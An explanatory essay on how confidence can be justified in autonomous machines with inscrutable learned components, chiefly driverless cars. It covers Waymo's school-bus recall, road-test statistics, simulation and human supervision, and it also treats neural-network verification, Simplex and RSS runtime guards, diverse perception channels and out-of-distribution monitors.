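On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether an earlier fix was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

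The finding shows that the November fix did not end the violations, but the fix may still have helped. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when the fix arrived. The period afterwards was longer and the fleet was growing, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if each car broke the rule less often. Waymo's reply also has limits, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and schools close for the summer. Both sides could settle the matter by counting how many school buses the cars met and how many they passed illegally, before and after each change. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

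The rule of three should also be applied to encounters. To show that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in a thousand stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, and a million miles of night driving would add almost none. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault that led to the recall, so the violations don't appear in the injury statistics, and a car can have an excellent crash record while repeatedly taking a risk that has not yet hurt anyone.

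### What an update does to earlier miles

Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the software release that introduced the school-bus fault. Those miles were good evidence about the software in use at the time, but they could not have revealed a fault introduced later.

The strictest response is to start counting again after every update. Suppose a version stays on the road for ten weeks and the fleet drives four million miles a week. If nobody dies in those 40 million miles, the rule of three puts the version's death rate below one per 13 million miles. Human drivers average about one death per 92 million miles, so ten weeks without a death could not show that the version is as safe as they are. Ten weeks would be long enough to measure injury crashes, since the cars would have about 27 at Waymo's present rate.

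Adding up the miles of all versions, as Waymo's public comparison does, gives a much tighter bound. The result is a fair summary of how the company's cars have performed, but using it to predict how the next version will perform assumes that updates do not make the cars worse. That assumption is often reasonable, because companies correct faults and the overall injury rate has stayed low through many releases. But Bev Littlewood and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* that using the old system's statistics as the prior for the new one makes predictions too optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be an improvement.

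How much of the earlier evidence still applies after a software change depends partly on whether engineers can read the change. If someone edits a written braking rule, a reviewer can find everything that uses the rule and repeat the tests that depend on it. Such a review can still miss an interaction, as happened with the August release. Retraining a network can change almost every parameter at once, and then nobody can say which earlier test results still apply. Leaving the software unchanged would keep the evidence valid but leave the known faults in place.

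### What simulation can add

Simulation can recover some of the evidence lost when the software is updated, because engineers can run the new version through thousands of old situations before any car uses it. It also lets them test rare events without waiting for them to happen on the road. The overall failure rate is found by multiplying how often each situation occurs by how likely the car is to fail in it, then adding the results. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles, and the car must hit such a child no more than once in a billion miles. The car can then fail in no more than one in 10,000 of these encounters. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion miles of road driving without such a collision, or 30,000 simulated encounters without one.

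The saving depends on somebody measuring on real roads how often children run out, and on the simulated children, vans and camera images resembling real ones closely enough to cause the same mistakes. The simulator cannot supply that measurement or guarantee that resemblance. If 30,000 runs use the same unrealistic child, they all share that flaw and do not count as 30,000 independent trials. The sum also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate.

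Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to measure its rate of fatal crashes, so it has used simulation to study them. John Scanlon and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes people cause. But a collection of human crashes is unlikely to include errors that people rarely make, such as hitting a pedestrian, stopping, and then pulling over with her still under the car.

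## Why autonomy and inscrutability together are harder than either alone

Road miles and simulations can justify only part of the confidence that a driverless car needs. With earlier machines, engineers made up the difference by understanding the design or by keeping a person close enough to catch mistakes. A machine that is both autonomous and inscrutable offers neither. The argument that this makes it especially hard to assure has five premises:

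1. Dangerous failures must be very rare.
2. Confidence that they are rare can come from understanding the design, from testing, or from a human who catches errors.
3. Inscrutability removes the understanding.
4. Autonomy removes the human.
5. Testing alone cannot fill the gap.

If all five hold, nobody can justify using such a machine without some further source of confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but lack this knowledge of learned components and so must treat them as untrusted black boxes. The review *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) cites Heckemann and colleagues, who noted that carmakers count the driver as part of a car's safety concept and that future cars will manoeuvre without a driver.

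Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, explain how the problems of autonomy and inscrutability compound. Suppose security staff use a learned system that flags possible threats on video, and it flags an unarmed person. If the staff decide what happens next, someone can look at the footage and see that there is no weapon. If the same detector is part of a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, perhaps out of radio range, nobody can correct the error before the weapon attacks. The operators could try to prevent such errors by restricting where they use the weapon, but they would need to know what confuses the detector, which is hard to find out when the detector is inscrutable.

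### Four combinations

| | A human can correct it in time | No human can correct it in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable design** | Airliner autopilot with conventional software | Docklands Light Railway |
| **Inscrutable model** | Driver assistance; a medical image reader checked by a radiologist | Driverless car with learned perception |

The Boeing 777 that left Perth in 2005 had both readable software and a pilot who could take over. Reviewers had missed a fault in the software, but the pilot switched off the autopilot and flew back.

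London's Docklands trains normally run without the protection of a human watching the track to prevent collisions, though each carries an attendant who can drive it if necessary. Engineers can make up for this by understanding the design, because the train's task is simple. Signals and barriers keep the track clear, so the software doesn't have to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. Stopping is also nearly always safe, since the signals hold the train behind.

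Supervised learned systems differ considerably in how much time a person has to check them. A radiologist can spend minutes on an image, looking at the same evidence as the model, while a driver may have only a second. The position of driver assistance in the table also depends on the hazard, so SMIRK's place for a missed pedestrian differs from its place for ghost braking.

### The interaction in numbers

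Suppose a learned driving model makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 hours on average, and a person at the wheel catches 999 of every 1,000 errors. Accidents then happen once every 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million hours. Without the person, every error becomes an accident, so to keep the car as safe as before, the model can make only one dangerous error every 10 million hours.

The amount of testing needed grows in proportion to the reliability required. By the rule of three, showing that a model errs less than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without an error, which 1,000 test cars could drive in 30 hours. Showing that it errs less than once in 10 million hours takes 30 million error-free hours, and the same 1,000 cars would have to drive day and night for almost three and a half years.

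This comparison makes the supervised car look easier to validate than it is, because engineers also need evidence of how reliably the driver catches errors. To show that drivers miss fewer than one error in 1,000, they need to observe drivers catching about 3,000 errors without a miss. If the model makes one error every 10,000 hours, collecting that many on the road would take about 30 million hours, as long as testing the unsupervised car. Supervision reduces the road testing needed only if engineers can stage the errors, for instance in a driving simulator. They can work out which errors to stage from the design of readable software, but for an inscrutable model they can stage only errors they have already seen or thought of. Inscrutability therefore weakens the evidence about the driver as well as the evidence about the model.

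Removing the human raises the required reliability by the same factor for a machine whose design engineers can read. But the engineers of a driverless train can justify much of that increase from the design, while for a learned model they have little to offer except more hours of testing. Removing the human also takes away a source of information about errors. In a supervised fleet of 1,000 such cars, somebody would catch an error about every ten hours, usually before it hurt anyone. Without supervision, engineers would learn of the same errors from crashes.

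The arithmetic counts every uncaught error as an accident, although many would do no harm because the road was empty, and it leaves out accidents that people cause by overriding a machine that was right. It also assumes that a person is as likely to catch one error as another, but low sun can dazzle a camera and a driver at the same moment. If 1 percent of the model's errors happened in such conditions, and the driver caught only half of those but all the others, there would be one accident every 2 million hours, five times the rate in the original example.

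The figure of 999 in 1,000 is also generous. If drivers catch 99 percent of errors, the threshold for a C1 rating under ISO 26262, removing the driver multiplies the number of uncaught errors by 100. If they caught only 85 percent, about the rate Mackworth's volunteers managed at first, removing them would multiply it by about seven. The difficulty that autonomy adds therefore depends on how reliably the human caught errors.

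### Supervising a machine that nobody can predict

How often a supervisor catches a machine's failures depends on the machine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a supervisor searches for signs of trouble among everything else happening. People do this worse when the signs are hidden or arrive late. A driver using ordinary cruise control can learn when to be ready to intervene, because it only holds a speed and plainly won't stop for a red light. A learned detector may fail in a scene that looks ordinary, as one did in the two nearly identical video frames that Burton and colleagues described, so the driver has no cue to pay closer attention.

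*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains this difficulty in terms of mental models, the ideas people form of how a machine behaves. Designers and operators need compatible mental models, and operators need to see an error before it does irreversible harm. Uber's operator in Tempe got an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. A better display would have helped her, but the designers of an inscrutable machine-learning model have an incomplete understanding of when it will fail, so they cannot give operators a complete one.

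Improving the model may not help as much as expected, because watching a reliable system dulls attention. Suppose developers make the model in the example ten times better, so that it errs once in 100,000 hours, but the driver's catch rate falls from 999 errors in 1,000 to 990. Accidents still happen once in 10 million hours. If the driver catches only 900, they happen once in a million hours. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) considers slowing the machine down or limiting what it may decide, so that people can keep up, but acknowledges that this loses much of the machine's value.

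The radiologist has more time but can still be misled. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), a model given a narrow task can omit a dangerous finding that it would otherwise have reported, and a clinician who trusts the model is then less likely to look for it. Suppose the model omits one tumour in 100, and the radiologist working alone misses one in ten. If these misses were independent, both would miss one tumour in 1,000. If the model's silence led the radiologist to miss three in ten, both would miss three in 1,000. The effect on the radiologist is a prediction based on earlier studies, which found that clinicians defer to automated advice even when it is wrong.

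A supervised machine can therefore be more dangerous than an unsupervised one. McDermid and colleagues suspect that cars that share control with a driver, at roughly SAE Levels 2 and 3, are more dangerous than cars at Levels 4 and 5. So giving some control back to a human won't necessarily make an inscrutable car safer. This is consistent with the argument, which is about how hard it is to justify confidence in a machine, not how many people the machine hurts.

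### How rare, and on what evidence

Nobody holds cars to the aircraft standard of one catastrophe in a billion hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, one death per 92 million miles is about one in 3 million hours, more than 300 times as frequent. To show only that its cars are no deadlier than average, a company needs roughly the distance Waymo has already driven, and Waymo's record on injuries is already strong evidence. The argument's largest concession is therefore that, for cars, the premise that testing cannot fill the gap is false for common harms and doubtful for deaths if cars need only match the average human rate. The premise holds if the public demands something like a tenfold improvement, and it holds for each new software version until that version has its own record. In *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) thought that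 driving experience was unlikely to be enough by itself, especially once security threats count. The point about security still stands, because past miles are a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker will do.

The list of three sources also omits physical limits on the harm a machine can do. A robot arm that is too light and slow to injure anyone needs no proof that its model rarely errs. The argument therefore does not apply to some factory and household robots, but it still applies to a two-ton car in traffic.

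People can also apply their judgement earlier. Wood and Rebera argue that experienced people can use opaque systems responsibly by judging when and where to deploy them, provided they know enough about how the systems function. Waymo's staff made such a judgement when they suspended the service during the San Francisco power cut, nearly an hour after the requests surged. This kind of judgement helps with dangers that build up over hours, but not with sudden ones, such as a child running into the road.

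Finally, engineers understand readable software less completely than the premise about inscrutability implies. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) cites a warning by American security agencies that investment in producing software has outstripped investment in understanding it for decades. People also overestimate how well they understand complicated systems until someone asks them to explain, step by step, how one works. And a mathematical proof that software is correct does not show that the model behind the proof fits the real world.

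Readability helps only if engineers use it, and they often don't, but it is still very valuable. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues ran an automated code check on YOLO, a widely used program for detecting objects in images, and found places where the code did not check data it had read and so could load wrong but plausible parameters into the network. No comparable check can examine the parameters themselves and identify which ones will make the network miss a pedestrian. The objection therefore reduces the difference between the two rows of the table but does not eliminate it.

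### Human drivers are inscrutable too

States let people drive alone after a short test, although nobody can inspect how a driver's brain makes decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect a double standard in demands for algorithmic transparency, since much human decision-making is also opaque. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) gives the hypothetical example of a driver who explains after a crash that he mistook a pedestrian in a flapping dark coat for a rubbish bag blowing in the wind. His explanation is no more certain than a computer's record of probabilities, and he was allowed to drive on the basis of a driving test and the hope that he would drive safely.

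Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the objection into two premises, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if it is, demanding more transparency from AI than from humans is a mistake. Hill rejects the argument, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. For safety, the second premise is the weak one, because engineers read a design to get evidence about future failures, and for human drivers that evidence comes from other sources.

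Much of the confidence placed in a licensed driver comes from abilities that people share. An examiner never checks whether a candidate can recognise someone in a wheelchair, because practically anyone who can see can do it. SMIRK's developers had to specify that the system must detect pedestrians regardless of their appearance, and then test it. Koopman notes in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) that maturity of judgement is the hard part of a human licence to replicate. A minimum age serves as a rough proxy for maturity in people, so even a brilliant twelve-year-old driver gets no licence, but age can't serve that purpose for software.

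People overestimate how well they understand each other. Young (2022) reports work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think the demand for transparent algorithms comes partly from a misguided belief that we understand how judges, recruiters and doctors decide. Trust in licensed drivers can rest on their record instead. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, over 10,000 times Waymo's driverless total, so we know roughly how often licensed drivers kill people. A driving test adds a little evidence about one member of this well-studied group. Driverless cars also receive software updates every few weeks, which makes their past record a less certain guide to how they will drive.

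A driving test for driverless cars could still be useful. Henry Liu, who runs a test centre for such cars at the University of Michigan, proposed one to keep poor performers off the road, but conceded that no test could prevent all crashes (Fortune, 2024). Koopman sees a road test as a check that good engineering has worked, but not a substitute for it.

The objection does defeat the claim that nobody should ever trust an inscrutable agent who acts alone. Society trusts such agents every day, but it does so because of an enormous and fairly stable record, which a new driving model does not yet have.

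### One fault in every car

Human drivers also differ from a fleet in that each makes their own mistakes. Suppose each of 3,000 drivers independently has a 1 percent chance of being blind to a particular danger. About 30 will have the blind spot, and almost certainly between 15 and 45. If 3,000 cars run the same software, and that software has a 1 percent chance of the same blind spot, either all the cars have it or none do. The average is 30 in both cases, so a shared fault doesn't by itself make driving more dangerous in the long run.

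Running the same software in every car makes the bad outcome much worse, because all the failures can happen at once and overwhelm whoever has to deal with them, as the stalled Waymo cars did in San Francisco. It would be absurd to examine one driver for a month, but one examination of the software covers all 3,000 cars, so a regulator can reasonably ask for far more than a half-hour drive. A single correction can also repair the whole fleet, whereas human drivers have to be taught individually.

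When every copy of a system runs the same software, they all share its faults, even if engineers can read that software. The Boeing 737 MAX, a conventional airliner, had such a fault. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a single faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. Regulators grounded every 737 MAX in March 2019. Boeing's engineers could read the rule responsible and rewrite it, but a learned model has no such rule to rewrite.

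### Is the open road the real difficulty?

The Docklands trains have no driver watching the track, yet they are comparatively easy to assure. A robot with an inscrutable model can work behind a locked fence without endangering anyone. Both cases suggest that the difficulty comes from the surroundings. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) attribute it to the complexity of the environment, the system and the task. They note that fully autonomous systems already exist on railways and in factories, where the environment is relatively controlled, and that there is a spectrum between those settings and the open road.

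If a driving model were completely readable, engineers could work out what the car would do in any situation they thought of, but not which situations it would meet. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise in cars even when nothing is broken, calls a circumstance that exposes a weakness a triggering condition. Under the standard, developers should find as many of these conditions as they can and argue that the remaining unknown ones are rare enough, but Burton and McDermid point out that it gives no guidance on setting a number for "enough". A readable model would reveal many unknown triggering conditions, since a reviewer might discover from the design that the detector handles wheelchairs poorly, but it would not reveal a situation that nobody had imagined.

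McDermid and colleagues rank machine learning second to the transfer of decisions from people to machines, and they analyse the two separately. One of their methods looks for errors in the machine's picture of its surroundings, and the other looks for decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. The Cruise robotaxi's failure to foresee the first collision belongs to the second category, since it had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly. A readable detector would not have changed that failure, so the ranking is plausible on this evidence.

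But the two difficulties are hard to separate in practice. Rueß and Burton also distinguish the difficulty of the task from that of the technique, and they observe that engineers turn to AI mainly where nobody can know the full details of the setting in advance. A fence along the track removes the need for a learned pedestrian detector, but engineers need one on an open road because nobody has managed to write down what a pedestrian looks like. The openness of the road is therefore the main reason the car is inscrutable. The objection limits the conclusion to open environments, which still covers the robotaxis and many of the home robots for which people most want an answer.

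McDermid and colleagues also hold that autonomy does not overturn established safety principles, such as the rule that engineers should look for single points of failure and remove them or reduce their effects. Rueß and Burton, by contrast, say that the basic assumptions of safety engineering no longer hold for AI systems. The first view seems better supported, because the rule about single points of failure explains the problem of autonomy rather well. When a driver is paying attention, both the model and the driver must fail for an accident to happen. Without an attentive driver, the model can become a single point of failure, and nobody can tell from its design how often it will fail. The traditional remedy is a second line of defence that fails for different reasons, but Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they did not know whether this was feasible for machine-learning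 systems.

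## Formal proofs and runtime guards

A learned model can be safe without being readable if something else limits what it can do. Before deployment, engineers can try to prove that the model's outputs will stay within certain bounds. During use, they can rely on a guard, a separate component that checks the model's actions and overrides unsafe ones. A proof covers every input in a stated range, including untested ones, but someone has to be able to describe that range. A guard only has to handle the current situation, but it needs a way to detect what that situation is.

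### Bounding a network's outputs

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a claim about the outputs. It proves the claim for every input in the range, finds an input for which the claim is false, or runs out of time. Many networks consist mostly of units called ReLUs. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and the network adds the two. A verifier has to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can output at most 1, so a quick bound on the total is 2, which is too loose. The verifier then splits the range. If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is also at most 1. This proves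 the claim for all of the infinitely many values of x.

Splitting is slow in larger networks because each unit that could be on or off doubles the number of cases. With 300 such units there are up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a verifier that avoids most of them. It treats the network as a set of equations and inequalities, and lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searches for a solution. It splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it several times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

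They tried this on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was more than certified aircraft hardware could comfortably hold. They then trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice: carry on, or turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested points.

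The verifier proved that 42 of the networks never advise carrying on in certain ranges of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving a claim about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the verifier timed out on the other four. The verifier also found an input for which one network's advice contradicted the original table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulation. Strictly speaking, the successful results fell slightly short of proof because the verifier rounded numbers to save time.

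The verifier proved these claims without anyone having to understand what any of the 300 units does, so the network's inscrutability no longer matters for them. But each proof covers only one claim, and someone has to think of that claim first.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest between them. The 2025 contestants had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu claim, some of which had originally taken days. The largest network the organisers set, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network, but verifiers do not routinely handle networks of that size. Verifiers can also be wrong. Contestants lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a correct one, and the organisers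 included some problems only to expose mistaken proofs.

### Proofs about a machine in motion

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one piece of advice at a time, but whether the aircraft avoids a collision depends on the whole sensory-motor loop, because each manoeuvre changes the network's next input. Reachability analysis extends the proof to that loop. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds. It bounds the commands the network could give in those states, uses the equations of motion to bound the states the machine could reach a moment later, and repeats the calculation from there. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the period covered.

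In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four such programs on 12 problems. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's speed when the car 79 to 100 metres ahead suddenly starts to slow down. The network makes 50 decisions over the next five seconds, during which the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four programs proved that it does, each in under four seconds.

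In another problem, networks tell a pilot how fast to climb or descend when a second aircraft is about 130 feet below. The two aircraft must stay at least 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds, even if the pilot always chooses the worst acceleration that the advice permits. Two of the programs proved that this requirement holds for the slowest of four starting rates of descent and found violations for the three faster ones.

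These calculations become harder as the loop runs. Each bound is slightly too generous, and the next step starts from the enlarged set, so the excess can grow until the proof fails. This happened with a network that steers one spacecraft towards another. It behaved well in simulation, but no program could prove that it would always respect its speed limit until the range of starting speeds was halved, and then one succeeded. The network has two layers of 256 units and roughly 68,000 parameters, about a hundredth as many as SMIRK's pedestrian detector.

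Each controller in the 2026 comparison has at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Of the 12 problems, the programs solved essentially the same ones as a year earlier, when Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, applied five programs to the same set. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, state that the best verifiers cannot yet handle the networks and motions of real autonomous machines. Their own method analyses the network and the motion together over all the time steps, so less of the excess builds up than with earlier methods.

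### No formula for a pedestrian

Faster verifiers would not be enough to prove that a car detects pedestrians, because a proof also needs a formal specification of what to detect. "The other aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as limits on five numbers, but no known formula over 150,000 pixel values expresses "there is a pedestrian in this image". Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, notes that engineers have no explicit specification of correct behaviour for a component like a pedestrian detector apart from its training data.

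Researchers therefore usually prove a weaker property called robustness. They try to show that, for a given image, no small change to the pixels, such as one brightness step out of 255, alters the network's answer. This is useful against an attacker who tampers with images. But if the network misses the pedestrian in the original image, the proof shows only that it will also miss her after any of those small changes. The proof also covers only tiny changes. When a pedestrian takes half a step to the left, many pixels change by far more than one brightness step, and the proof no longer applies. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise object that accurate perception matters, not robustness, and add that even robustness guarantees had not scaled up to a self-driving car's object detector.

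The 2025 contest supports this. It included a version of the object detector YOLO with its main part replaced by a much smaller network and its images shrunk to 52 by 52 pixels. The claim to be proved was only that at least one box would still identify the same object after small changes to the image. The contest's two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had only two or three layers and classified about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

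A cleverer approach is to have another network supply the missing formula. Kaulen and colleagues describe one network that generates pictures of the road with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second that estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network takes only five numbers as input, and a verifier can check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance over a range of values. The proof covers real changes in the scene rather than just changes to individual pixels. But it applies only to pictures the first network can generate, and nobody can prove that these include everything a camera will record on the road.

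### The Simplex architecture

If engineers cannot prove that a model will always act safely, they can check each action as it comes. The classic design for this is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can fully assure, and a switch between them. At each moment:

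1. The complex controller, which may be a learned model, proposes an action.
2. The switch calculates where the machine could be by the next check if it took that action.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the switch lets the action through.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over until the machine is well clear of danger.

Suppose a learned model flies a small unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map. The aircraft is heading straight for the boundary at 20 metres a second, and the simple controller can only make a level turn with the wings banked at 30 degrees. In still air this turn has a radius of about 71 metres, which is how much closer the aircraft gets to the boundary before it flies parallel to it. If the switch checks once a second, the aircraft can travel 20 metres between checks. The simple controller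 must therefore take over while the boundary is still at least 91 metres away, plus a margin for wind and navigation error.

Step 3 is central to the design because a switch that waited until the aircraft reached the boundary would detect the violation too late to prevent it. Engineers need to assure the simple controller, the switch and the sensors that both depend on, but they need to know almost nothing about the complex controller. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

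Simplex also needs a simple action that reliably makes the machine safe. An aircraft with space around it can turn back. A self-driving car can usually stop, but stopped cars have blocked fire crews in San Francisco, and a car that stops on a fast road can be hit from behind.

### A safe distance for cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies similar reasoning to traffic. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS includes rules for changing lanes, giving way and driving past places where someone may be hidden. Its best-known rule sets the minimum gap a car must keep from the car in front in case that car suddenly brakes as hard as it can.

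Let v be the speed of the following car and w the speed of the car in front. The following car needs a time t to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. The minimum safe distance is:

vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − w² / 2B

The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, no gap is needed.

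Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), t is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 5 and B is 8. The following car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes, by which time it is moving at 21 metres a second. It needs another 44.1 metres to stop, while the car in front needs 25. The minimum distance is 10.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. If the gap falls below that, a guard that enforces the rule brakes the following car, whatever the learned model outputs.

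The mathematics guarantees that the following car will not hit the one in front only if the assumed numbers are right. If engineers assume that the following car can also brake at 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance falls to about 13 metres, which would be far too short on a wet road. But very cautious numbers leave large gaps that other drivers move into, and the car then has to slow down again to restore the distance.

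### Guards that have to see

An RSS guard is readable, and engineers can verify its arithmetic. But it needs the distance and speed of the next car, which usually come from the same perception system that the rest of the car uses. If that system misses a stationary lorry, the guard doesn't account for it and lets the car drive on.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish between two kinds of guarded system. In an assuredly guarded system, the guards use no machine learning for perception or action. The aircraft inside the geofence is an example, because its guard can locate it with conventional navigation and turn it back with conventional guidance. Many robots can work inside similar "virtual cages". In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard itself depends on machine learning, typically for perception, as it does in most self-driving cars. This reintroduces the inscrutability that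 the guard was meant to make harmless. Engineers may verify the guard's rules completely and still be unable to say how often it will fail, because they can't interpret the detector that supplies its information.

Engineers can avoid this by giving the guard cruder sensors. A radar can measure the distance to an object without identifying it, and in the Tempe crash it detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Bloomfield and Rushby consider automatic emergency braking of this kind a possible backup for a self-driving car, but see several problems. Braking does not help with every hazard. They cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. A crude guard also brakes for harmless things, which is why SMIRK uses a neural network to check what its radar has detected. And the main driving system has to avoid triggering the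 emergency brake, which sometimes means replacing a safe manoeuvre with a worse one.

Designers can sometimes change the system's task instead, so that an assured guard becomes possible. A driverless shuttle bus needs learned perception if it shares the road with pedestrians, but it can have an assured guard if it runs on its own fenced track. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest giving a car several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions such as slow traffic or an open motorway. The car would then need a way to recognise which conditions apply. They think this may be easy enough to do without machine learning, but they have not shown it.

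### Two channels in numbers

If no single guard is good enough, engineers can add a second perception system that works differently, for example one that uses lidar where the first uses cameras. Suppose each system misses a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, and the car hits the obstacle only if both miss it. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million encounters.

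The result depends almost entirely on how often they fail together:

| Share of the first channel's failures that also defeat the second | Encounters per joint failure |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 100 million |
| 1% | 1 million |
| 10% | 100,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

If a tenth of the first channel's failures also defeat the second, the pair fails a tenth as often as the first channel alone, but a thousand times as often as multiplying the two failure probabilities would suggest.

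Channels can fail together even if they share no parts, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose one encounter in 100 is hard, such as one in heavy rain, and each channel independently misses one obstacle in 100 in hard encounters and none in easy ones. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 encounters overall. Both fail together once in 1 million encounters, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent overall.

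John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this effect in ordinary software in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have. Learned detectors may be more alike than those programs were, since their developers often use similar network designs and training images, and the rarest scenes are missing from everyone's data.

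Testing cannot easily show that the two channels are as good as independent. Engineers would have to show that no more than one in 10,000 of the first channel's failures defeats the second. By the rule of three, that takes about 30,000 failures of the first channel, and therefore 300 million encounters, the same number needed to test the pair as a single system. A more modest claim needs far less testing. About 30 failures of the first channel, none shared by the second, would support the claim that no more than a tenth of the first channel's failures defeat the second, and collecting them would take about 300,000 encounters.

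This matters for Mobileye's plan to build one perception system from cameras and another from radar and lidar. The company has argued that it can validate each separately with far less data than a combined system would need. This saves data only to the extent that the two systems fail independently, which is the hardest part of the argument to support with evidence.

Diversity is still worth having. Bloomfield and Rushby compare it with nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it if it strays, and a simple shutdown system guarantees safety. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, though the safety guarantee doesn't depend on it. In a car, the main system might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. An emergency brake would detect an unknown obstacle at the last moment and stop violently. A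 second learned system that treats every object as solid could change lanes earlier, so the crude but assured brake would rarely have to act.

### Detecting the unfamiliar

Another kind of guard checks the input instead of the action. If the camera shows something unlike the training data, the detector's answer is less reliable and the car can slow down. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include such checks in a monitor with separate guards for the surroundings, the system's health and its behaviour. SMIRK also includes an input check, in the network that compares each image with its training images.

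The usual methods measure how far a new image is from the nearest training examples, or how improbable it is given all of them. Comparing raw pixels works badly, so the methods compare features learned by a network. Dietterich explains the weakness of this approach with an experiment that he and Alexander Guyer published in 2022. They trained a network on six classes of pictures and then tested it on four new ones. Training had pushed the known classes outwards from the centre of the network's feature space. Most of the new pictures stayed near the centre, where a monitor could detect them, but many landed among the known classes. The network had learned only the features it needed to tell its six classes apart, and these could not always distinguish a new kind of object from a known one.

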